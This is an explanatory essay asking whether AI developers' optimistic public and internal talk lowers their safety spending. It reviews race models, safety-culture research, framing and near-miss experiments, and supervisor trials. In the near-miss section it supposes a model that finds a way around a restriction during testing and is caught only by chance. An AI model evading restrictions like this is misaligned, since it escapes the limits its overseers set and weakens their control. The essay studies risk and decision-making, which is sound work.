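# Does Optimistic Talk by AI Developers Change What They Spend on Safety?

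## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their leaders often speak hopefully about AI to investors, lawmakers and journalists, and they also decide how much their companies spend on preventing harm. Critics argue that leaders who dwell on the promise of AI end up spending too little on guarding against its dangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for AI companies, describes the industry's apparent attitude to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there".

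Optimistic framing means statements by an organisation's leaders that stress benefits, or that present the risks as small or manageable, whether or not the speaker believes them. Safety investment means the staff, money, computing power and testing time that an organisation gives to preventing harm from its products. Both are matters of degree. The leaders whom critics call optimists have also said alarming things, and *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) collects some from 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at about 10 to 25 percent. A test of the critics' claim therefore has to measure how hopeful a leader's statements are and record which audience each one addressed.

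The claim has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form is that hopeful talk lowers safety investment, so a company would have spent more on safety if its leaders had spoken more soberly and nothing else had changed. The weak form is only that companies or years with more hopeful talk tend to have less safety investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same distinction about a related claim, that talk of existential risk from AI feeds hype and investment. It considers separately whether the investment exists alongside the talk and whether the talk causes it. If the strong form is true, persuading leaders to speak more carefully would raise safety spending. If only the weak form is true, hopeful talk is at most a warning sign, and leaders could drop it without spending more on safety.

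As of early December 2026, no published study appears to estimate the effect of optimistic framing on safety investment at AI developers. Even the weak form lacks a direct test, because nobody seems to have matched leaders' statements to safety budgets. Most related research covers only talk. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored texts by seven AI executives on how closely they adhered to a pro-technology doctrine and found that the scores rose over time for five of them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked the vocabulary of OpenAI's website, where mentions of safety rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) does compare 16 companies' words with their actions, but it covers only specific promises and leaves out budgets.

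The closest match is a study by two Federal Reserve economists, Kalyani and Li (2026), *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, which analysed the quarterly earnings calls of US listed companies. In the sentences that mention AI, they counted positive words, subtracted negative ones, and divided by the length of the call. They labelled a company AI-positive when its score was at least one standard deviation above the long-run average. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment grew roughly 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies than at the rest. Two years earlier, it had grown more slowly at AI-positive companies, and in October 2024 Bass, Dueholm and colleagues (2024), in *AI Hype or Reality?*, found a sharp rise in executives' AI talk with no similar rise in spending. Because the link changed direction within two years, it is weak evidence that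 optimism causes investment. The companies themselves attributed their spending to strong demand for computing, which would also make executives more optimistic. The figures cover total investment, mostly in data centres, and do not show safety spending separately. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares at the time.

### What leaders say, believe and pass on

"Optimism" at an AI company can refer to four things, and arguments about the subject often run them together.

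Public statements are the easiest to collect, but lawyers, investors and press officers shape them the most. What leaders tell their staff can affect spending more directly, because employees write the budget requests and plan the tests. Leaders send these messages through speeches and memos, but also through smaller signals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI with past industrial disasters, mentions that a chief operating officer of Meta named her conference room "Only Good News". An employee with an awkward test result could infer from the name alone that it would be unwelcome.

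Optimism can also lie in leaders' beliefs, which outsiders cannot observe. Researchers who study executives in other industries infer overconfidence, usually from share options that an executive has held for too long. Finally, optimism can be the general mood of an organisation, which may outlast any particular leader. Kroll and colleagues describe an "optimism bias" as pervasive across Silicon Valley, one that no single chief executive created or could end by changing tone.

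These four can differ. A chief executive may reassure investors and press engineers about a dangerous flaw on the same day, and AI developers' reassuring messages have at times not matched their conduct. Even if a study found that public speeches had no effect on spending, internal messages could still have a large one.

### What a company might cut

Safety investment has several parts, which can change independently. A company can keep its safety staff but give them less computing power for experiments. It can protect the budget for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the weakness can be fixed before release) but shorten the time between the last test and the launch. Measurements can also differ when a company is growing. If it doubles its safety team while its total staff quadruples, the company can accurately say that its safety team has doubled,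 and critics can accurately say that the team's share of staff has halved.

It is also hard to define what counts as safety work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that an AI system's safety and intelligence are intertwined, so a general advance in capability often improves some safety scores too. A developer could then count ordinary product work as safety work, and the same text warns of "safetywashing", or overstating one's commitment to safety. One way around this problem is to use a narrow measure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model, treats safety investment as the number of data points a company collects for safety training. That measure works for a mathematical model, but it leaves out most of what the critics have in mind, including staff who can delay a launch.

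How much safety spending achieves depends on whether anyone has the authority to stop a release, and that authority hardly appears in a budget. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power among the hazards they see in AI companies, and ask what use a red-team exercise is if leadership routinely ships products that fail it.

Risk acceptance is the level of danger at which an organisation still goes ahead with training, release or operation. Other industries sometimes put a number on it. Wasil and colleagues cite the US requirement that a reactor design show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. For AI they suggest, only as an illustration, a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 on the risk that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security threat. Spending and risk acceptance can rise together. A company that has just paid for a large safety programme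 may feel entitled to release a more dangerous system, and a study of the budget alone would record an improvement.

### Four explanations for the same pattern

Suppose the owner of a coach company tells customers and staff that the fleet has never been in better shape, and cuts the maintenance budget in the same year. Four explanations are consistent with both the optimistic talk and the cut.

- **Talk changes spending.** The mechanics hear that all is well and stop asking for parts. Managers who might have argued for the old budget let it go.
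- **Belief drives both.** The owner sincerely thinks the coaches are sound, says so, and sees no reason to pay for more inspections. Silence would have saved no brake pads.
- **Competition or money drives both.** A rival has cut its fares, so the owner needs to reassure passengers and to save money at once.
- **Safety progress makes the owner hopeful.** The company bought new coaches last year. They need less repair, and the owner has good grounds for the cheerful announcement.

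Only the first story supports the strong claim. Its AI version has some support from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), which suggests that believing in an AI race, whether or not the race is real, may lead people to cut corners on safety to win. If so, a story can change conduct by being widely believed. But the paper argues this to motivate a mathematical model and does not measure it, and a story about a race differs from a story about a bright future.

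Competition and belief are both confounders, meaning third factors that influence both the talk and the spending and so make them look linked when neither affects the other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains how competition could affect the spending. When one company speeds up by investing less in safety, its rivals can expect to place lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety investment, and the process can repeat.

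*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some support. It reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Those who were ahead tended to play more safely, though this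 result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these two patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need repeating. Still, players chose Unsafe development without hearing any optimistic talk from a leader.

A confounder can also hide a real effect. A developer that has just raised a lot of money may talk more optimistically and hire more safety researchers in the same month. Optimism and safety investment would then rise together in the raw figures, even if the developer would have hired even more safety researchers without the optimistic talk.

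The story of the new coaches is an example of reverse causation, in which the safety work comes first and makes the leaders more optimistic. Research on workplace injuries shows how hard this is to rule out. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) pooled earlier studies that compared injury rates with employees' views of safety at work. Most researchers had assumed that the views affected the injuries. Beus and colleagues separated the studies by which had come first, and found a correlation of −0.24 between a group's views and its later injuries, and −0.29 between past injuries and later views. (Zero would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.) They call the difference very small, and each figure rests on about ten results. On the narrower question of whether employees thought management was committed to safety, views predicted later injuries more strongly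 (−0.30) than injuries predicted later views (−0.22). Influence seems to run both ways, and a survey that measured views and injuries in the same week could not have separated the two effects.

Timing also helps to separate the four explanations at AI developers. If causation runs in reverse, the safety progress must come before the hopeful talk. If competition is responsible, several companies should change their tone and their budgets at about the same time, for instance after a rival's release. Belief is the hardest to separate from talk. It would help to find leaders whose words don't match their beliefs, such as a worried leader who sounds cheerful for investors, or a confident one whom lawyers have told to sound careful.

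### Safety culture, safety climate and the comparison with dangerous industries

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The document directly links leaders' words to resources. It says that policies set at the top shape how individuals behave, and it calls for a written statement to all staff that safety comes before production and schedules if necessary, and for enough experienced people to do the work without undue haste. This is the judgement of experienced engineers, and the IAEA did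 not measure how much changing the statement changes the staffing. *Safety Culture* also predicts that every organisation that reads its description will insist "this is what we do already", which would make the effect harder to measure.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and easier to measure. It is what employees say in a survey about how much their managers put safety first. Washburn, writing for the Campbell Institute at the US National Safety Council, calls it a snapshot of the culture at a particular moment. A survey may give a good result while operations run smoothly and a different one once they fall behind.

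Several proposals would apply these ideas to AI. Wasil and colleagues suggest assessments modeled on the IAEA's, with site visits, interviews and staff surveys that cover leaders' commitment to safety and the resources for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors judge whether a developer has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults, as well as checking that policies exist. The grades available so far assess only documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers on their safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. A low score may mean that a developer's risk culture is poor, or only that its framework doesn't describe that culture.

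Researchers turn to nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight because those industries have faced the same conflict between schedule and safety for decades and have produced injury statistics, surveys and accident reports. Kroll and colleagues argue that the conditions that preceded earlier disasters, such as constant rush and the suppression of bad news, are widespread in the technology sector. They also warn against treating culture as something managers can install like an operating system.

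The comparison has weak points. A power plant runs a design that engineers have already analysed, whereas an AI developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it. Workplace injuries happen to the employees who fill in the surveys, so they have a personal reason to notice lax management, but much of the harm critics fear from AI would fall on people outside the company.

### How strong each kind of evidence is

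Experiments provide the clearest evidence of cause. If researchers randomly assign people to hear a hopeful or a sober message, and the two groups then choose differently, the message is the likely reason. But these experiments are not very realistic, because most participants are not executives and the stakes are small.

Data on real companies show actual spending decisions, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of talk. Following many companies over several years is better than comparing them once, because each company can be compared with its own past. Even then, a competitor's surprise launch can shift both talk and spending in the same quarter. The best non-experimental evidence would come from an outside event that directly changed only how leaders talk.

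Accident investigators can often read internal memos and question the people who wrote them, so they can trace a decision step by step, which no statistical study can do. But they rarely visit organisations where leaders were just as hopeful and nothing went wrong. Former employees may be the only source on what leaders said in private, though people who leave and speak out are seldom typical of their colleagues. A company's own publications are good evidence of what it promised but weaker evidence of what it did. Theory can show that an effect is possible and under what conditions, but not that it happens.

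AI also has few cases to study. Only about a dozen companies publish safety frameworks, and most of them began doing so within the last few years. These companies watch and copy one another, so even complete records of their budgets and speeches would provide very few independent comparisons.

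## What economic and organisational theory predicts

### A company deciding alone

Consider a company that has no rivals and must decide how much to spend on preventing one disaster. Its leaders believe that the disaster has probability p if they spend nothing, and that it would cost the company L. Each million dollars of safety spending removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk remains, so spending s million multiplies the probability by exp(−ks), where k stands for the effectiveness of the spending. The company wants the smallest possible sum of safety spending and expected loss:

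s + pL·exp(−ks)

Another dollar of spending is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. The two are equal when kpL·exp(−ks) = 1, which gives the best level of spending:

s* = ln(kpL)/k

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If kpL is 1 or less, even the first dollar spent prevents no more than a dollar of expected loss, so the company spends nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $1,000 million, p is 0.1 and k is 0.05 per million dollars, so each million removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk. The company then spends about $32.2 million. If its leaders become more hopeful and halve their estimate of p to 0.05, spending falls by 43 percent, to about $18.3 million.

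With either estimate of p, the leaders in this example spend until they believe the remaining chance of disaster is 2 percent, so the hopeful leaders do not think they are accepting more danger. If the original estimate was right, they actually face a 4 percent chance. The mistake raises the company's expected costs by only about $6 million, so it would be hard to notice in the company's accounts. L covers only the company's own losses, so it excludes harm to outsiders who cannot recover damages. Halving the estimate of L cuts spending by exactly as much as halving the estimate of p.

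Optimism about safety work, by contrast, can raise spending. With p still at 0.1 and L at $1,000 million, leaders who think safety research achieves little, with k at 0.012, spend about $15.2 million. If they come to believe that k is 0.02, they spend about $34.7 million, because more research now seems worth buying. Spending peaks at $36.8 million when k is about 0.027, then falls as k rises further, because each dollar achieves so much that the company needs fewer of them. A chief executive who says "we can solve safety" might therefore be about to spend more or less, and a study that scored speeches only as hopeful or gloomy would mix the two cases.

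Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that expects less harm from its product than society does, and assume that regulators cannot observe its beliefs. The developer chooses between releasing the product to everyone and first testing it on a limited group. Optimism could push this choice either way, because a developer that expects little harm sees less need for a test but, in the model, also expects the results to reassure the public. Guerreiro and colleagues do not estimate how optimistic real developers are. They quote Sam Altman, who accepts that the risks are real but thinks the only way to deal with them is to "ship product and learn". Someone with that view could sincerely favour safety work after release and still see little point in months of testing beforehand.

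### Developers in a race

If each dollar of safety spending also delays the company's product and so loses it c dollars of business to rivals, the best level of spending becomes ln(kpL/(1 + c))/k. With L and k as in the first example, the formula gives the following values.

| Business lost per dollar of safety spending | Spending if p = 0.1 | Spending if p = 0.05 | Cut caused by halving p |
|---|---|---|---|
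| $0 | $32.2m | $18.3m | $13.9m |
| $1 | $18.3m | $4.5m | $13.9m |
| $3 | $4.5m | $0 | $4.5m |
| $4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Mild competition lowers spending but doesn't change the effect of optimism in dollars. Under severe competition, optimism can reduce spending only slightly because little is left, and at a cost of $4 both the sober leader and the hopeful one spend nothing. A company in a race also controls only part of the danger. If three identical companies each contribute a third of p, and a disaster at any of them would ruin all three, each has reason to spend only about $10.2 million, even with no business to lose and every leader believing that p is 0.1.

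*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, shows that competition can lead teams to cut safety even when none of them is optimistic about the danger. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, and e is the enmity between teams, which runs from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). With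 two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams makes both of them choose full safety. Teams in this model would learn nothing new from warnings about the danger, because each already knows exactly how dangerous its choice is.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. In the model, adding companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*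 that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". That would explain why some leaders warn of catastrophe and invest billions anyway, and it means that pessimism alone need not produce caution.

Beliefs about danger can still matter in a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. In an equilibrium, neither company would gain by changing its behaviour alone. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind studied. At intermediate levels, the companies may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of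 the other. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. If leaders act on their beliefs about the danger, a large change in belief within one of these ranges may have no effect, while a small change that crosses a boundary could end restraint altogether.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculated similar boundaries for the race game in their experiment. If each player must either always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe, universal unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 51.5 percent, and universal safe play is the only one above about 92.1 percent. Between those values, both are equilibria. Their 60 and 90 percent groups are both in this range, which may partly explain why the two groups behaved so similarly.

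How much a race weakens developers' response to danger depends on the size of the prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much computing power to put into making its models more capable, weighing the danger that an extra month of delay would remove against what it would lose by arriving later. In the main scenario, a racing developer accepts the delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as would justify the same delay under a rule binding all three. Most of the difference comes from competition for the commercial prize, and the rest from each developer counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The figure of 33 rests on assumptions.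 Gan chose the strength of competition so that the three developers would put half their computing power into capability research, and assumed a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed. With an assumed chance of 25 percent, the ratio drops to about 7.

These models predict different effects from optimism about safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. In Gan's model, developers speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent, whereas it would fall to 63 percent if developers kept their original pace. Timing may explain part of the difference. Gan's developers choose a constant share for capability research at the start, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste.

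The models also differ on how openness about capabilities affects safety, which matters because leaders' hopeful talk is often about how capable their systems are. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds when both teams know each other's capabilities. A chief executive's boasts could therefore reduce safety at rival companies that believe them, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In their model, companies can react to what they see, whereas the teams in the older model choose only once.

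One unusually cautious developer may not help much either. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model the effect of subsidising one developer's computing power when all developers split their spending between safety and performance. The subsidy often reduces the danger if that developer cares much more about safety than its rivals, but can often increase it if the developer cares only somewhat more. Measuring only the subsidised developer's safety spending would miss any effect on its rivals.

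### Where extra computing power for safety would come from

The one-company model measures safety spending in dollars, but a frontier developer must also divide a limited supply of chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies how a single regulated developer divides its computing power. In the reference case, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies later danger by exp(−S), the same form as in the one-company model. Returns diminish, so doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

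Gan models a regulator who wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe while limiting both how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays the finished system and its services. The better choice depends on how much of the computing power could serve customers once the takeoff period is over. If that share is above about 63.5 percent, customers gain enough from an early finish that they should give up the computing power. Below that level, capability research should contribute as well. The threshold depends on the model's assumptions, including how much computing power research already uses. Anthropic's accounts for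 the first half of 2026 put at least 73 percent of its computing spending outside paying customers, which under Gan's rule suggests taking the computing power from capability research.

When customers supply all the extra computing power, and safety research gets most of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18-month takeoff period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the chance of catastrophe is about 40 percent if the government caps the risk companies may take, and Gan chose to treat that figure as the effect of a 12-month pause. The results follow from these judgments and assumptions and don't measure how dangerous any actual developer is.

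The most useful result on optimism is that the threshold stays at 63.5 percent whether the assumed chance of catastrophe is 75, 25, 10 or 5 percent. It falls to 38.2 percent when safety research is a tenth as productive. So where the computing power should come from depends on whether a person thinks safety work succeeds, but not on how likely they think catastrophe is. This holds only because the regulator in the model has already fixed how much service customers may lose. Someone who thought catastrophe unlikely would presumably set that limit lower, so the harm from optimism would come when the limit is set.

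### Routes from talk to spending other than belief

None of these models includes talk directly, though all include beliefs or incentives. Optimistic talk can change spending by persuading the people who set budgets that the danger is smaller. If it does, their private estimates of risk should fall after they hear it, and spending should follow those estimates. Talk could also affect spending in several other ways, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changes.

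**What staff feel free to raise.** If leaders keep saying that everything is on track, an engineer with a worrying test result may decide to rerun the test or wait until after the launch to mention it. The people who set budgets then hear of fewer problems and see less reason to fund solutions, even if they are not optimistic themselves. This effect depends mainly on what leaders tell staff, so optimism in a newspaper interview should matter less than optimism at an all-hands meeting. If the effect is real, reported problems should fall without a fall in actual problems. Signed reports should drop more than anonymous ones, and after release users should find more faults that staff had already noticed.

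**Who joins and who leaves.** People choose employers partly by what the leaders say. A company that talks mostly about benefits may attract people who share that outlook and lose those who would have argued for a bigger safety budget, even if nobody changes their mind. Because hiring takes time, any fall in safety spending should happen over a year or more, and it should not reverse quickly if the leaders return to sober language. Surveys could distinguish this effect from persuasion. Persuasion should make the same employees' answers more hopeful than they were a year earlier, whereas staff turnover should change the average answer mostly because different people are answering. Sober talk could have the opposite effect and attract safety researchers, even if the leaders never intended to hire more of them.

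A public promise can raise safety spending if breaking it would hurt the company, whatever the leader's tone. Outsiders must be able to tell whether the company kept the promise, and someone, such as a court, a regulator or a large customer, must be able to impose a penalty if it didn't. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured gave outsiders a quantity to check, but that alone did not create a penalty for missing it. An optimistic promise backed by an audit should therefore raise spending more than a grave warning with no audit. Where promises bind, spending should rise on the promised items, especially before deadlines, and could fall on items that the promise leaves out.

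Binding promises could affect rivals too. According to the University of Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one company credibly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down as well. But in Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the commercial prize is compared with what each company would lose in a catastrophe. In the main scenario, when one of three developers cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls about a quarter as much as it would if all three made the same cut. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties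 or limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and don't commit the speaker to anything. If careful and careless companies both gain by sounding hopeful to investors, investors can't learn anything about safety from a company's tone. Companies should then change their tone to suit the audience without changing what they spend on safety, and any link between tone and safety spending should disappear once researchers account for competition and financial resources.

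Even cheap talk can matter when companies are trying to guess each other's plans. In Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate range of danger, where both racing and restraint are stable, a public call to slow down might help companies settle on restraint. They mention as a possible case Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development of AI capabilities, for which Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If those statements worked by coordinating expectations, several companies should have changed their plans at around the same time, without a contract or law requiring it. If the danger is in the low range, where racing is the only equilibrium, the statements should not have changed the companies' plans.

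**Statements as a substitute for spending.** Customers, regulators and recruits want to know that a company takes safety seriously, and a well-written statement costs less than a testing team. If the statement satisfies them, the company has less to fear from neglecting the work, which means a smaller L in the one-company model. A solemn speech about catastrophic risk could satisfy them as well as an optimistic one, so advice to speak more gravely could backfire. The substitution should be strongest for work that outsiders cannot see, such as internal testing, and weakest for published research. It should also shrink when a law or an auditor forces companies to disclose what they spend on safety, because customers and regulators could then judge the spending directly. Such disclosure would do much less to help an engineer who is still afraid to report a bad result.

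## Experiments on framing, near misses and managers' safety messages

Psychologists have tested some possible effects of leaders' words by varying what people read or hear and recording what they then do. Some results support the critics of AI companies, and others suggest the opposite.

### Describing the same risk in two ways

The best-known experiment on wording is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described by deaths, and only 22 percent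 chose the certain option when it meant that 400 people would die. Both programmes save 200 people on average, and the change in wording alone shifted support for the certain option by 50 percentage points.

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The reversal appeared again but was about half as large as in the original experiment.

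A gain or loss frame differs from optimism because both versions of the disease problem contain the same facts, whereas a hopeful chief executive may give a lower estimate of the danger or not mention it. The result also counts against the critics' claim, because the more cheerful wording led more people to avoid the gamble. A company's board that reacted the same way might choose more cautiously after hearing what a safety programme would protect than after hearing what could be lost.

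Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and often take risks to escape a loss that they would not take for a gain. They mention that racetrack bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when bettors who have lost money see a chance to get even. A developer that regards second place as a loss might gamble for the same reason. That would fit the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players who were ahead tended to play more safely. If so, a gloomy message about falling behind a rival could harm safety more than a hopeful one about the benefits of AI.

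Wording also affects how much people value protection. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People found the vaccine more attractive when told it worked perfectly against one of two equally likely strains than when told it worked in half of all cases. A safety team might therefore get more money for a plan to eliminate one named danger than for one to lower the total danger by the same amount, whatever the mood of its leaders.

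Framing effects seem to persist when real money is at stake. The students who answered a classroom questionnaire about an imaginary disease had nothing to lose, but when Tversky and Kahneman attached real payoffs to a different problem about gains and losses, they saw much the same inconsistent choices as before.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, quoted by Georgetown University, covers incidents, other than accidents, that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) uses the term more narrowly, for events in which chance helped to avert a failure. When a safeguard prevents an accident, managers have some evidence that the safeguard works, but if luck prevented it, the next flight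 could still end in an accident.

In Dillon and Tinsley's first experiment, participants read about a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance, depending on the version, and then rated the manager. The lucky manager's ratings were similar to the successful manager's, and both differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so inexperience does not explain the result. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to spend money on preventing a failure they have so far escaped by luck.

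Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change later decisions. In one experiment, some participants read data on failures with a paragraph about near misses, and a comparison group read the same data without it. In another, the researchers offered students payoffs for running a simulated vehicle day by day and provided estimates of wheel damage on request. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier alternative and felt less at risk.

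Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose engineers find a fault and think it equally likely that it wrecks 10 percent of missions or 50 percent, for an overall estimate of 30 percent. If one mission flies with the fault and survives, they should lower the estimate to about 24 percent. But if they already know that the fault wrecks 30 percent of missions, one safe flight should not change the estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating in this way, and concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

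This distinction matters when measuring executives' beliefs. The head of an AI company could quote the same chance of catastrophe every year while growing more comfortable with it, and a researcher who tracked only the quoted figure would miss the change.

Near misses can also make people careless even when leaders don't encourage it. Tinsley has since written that organisations often fail to learn from near misses, sometimes because of dysfunctional leadership but also because of more basic psychological factors. A run of good luck could therefore be another confounder, because it would make leaders sound more hopeful and everyone less willing to pay for safety, even if nobody listened to the leaders.

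A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) describes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hurricanes, deep-water oil drilling and other hazards. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

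Leaders of AI developers often have a similar choice about how to describe an event. Suppose a model finds a way around a restriction during testing, and an engineer happens to notice before it does any damage. A leader could tell staff that the company caught the problem, or that it caught the problem only by chance. Both statements would be true, but the research suggests that the second would lead to more precautions. The research is also relevant to Sam Altman's view that companies must release products to learn about their risks. If staff count every release that ends well as a success, they will learn less from those releases than he expects.

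### Messages that help people notice near misses

Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, tested whether an organisation's messages could counter the tendency to mistake luck for success. In three studies, they gave MBA students and NASA managers and contractors subtle cues that encouraged accountability, a sense of the project's importance or risk aversion. The cues made participants examine near misses more critically.

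*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* combines laboratory experiments with a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions. In the database, projects reported near misses at a higher rate when the safety climate was stronger and when more was at stake. These records alone cannot show that climate or stakes caused the higher rate, because important missions may have more engineers looking for anomalies. The experiments make a causal effect more plausible, since both factors also helped participants tell near misses from successes. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* adds that recognition improves when leaders emphasise safety relative to other goals, such as efficiency.

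Noticing more near misses does not by itself raise spending, because a manager still has to ask for money to fix the cause and someone has to approve the request. The finding about a project's importance complicates the case against optimistic talk. Leaders who say that AI will cure diseases or transform the economy are also telling staff that their work is important. That might make staff more alert to warning signs, even while assurances that the risks are manageable make them less alert.

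### Trials with supervisors

Field trials have changed what supervisors say at work and tracked the results for months. Dov Zohar, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, developed the method that most of these trials use. In Zohar (2002), *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, researchers repeatedly asked workers about their conversations with their supervisor. Each supervisor received weekly feedback on how often those conversations were about safety. Section managers saw the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority. The share of conversations about safety rose from 9 percent to an average of 58 percent. Minor injuries fell significantly in the 18 groups whose supervisors took part but did not change in 18 control groups.

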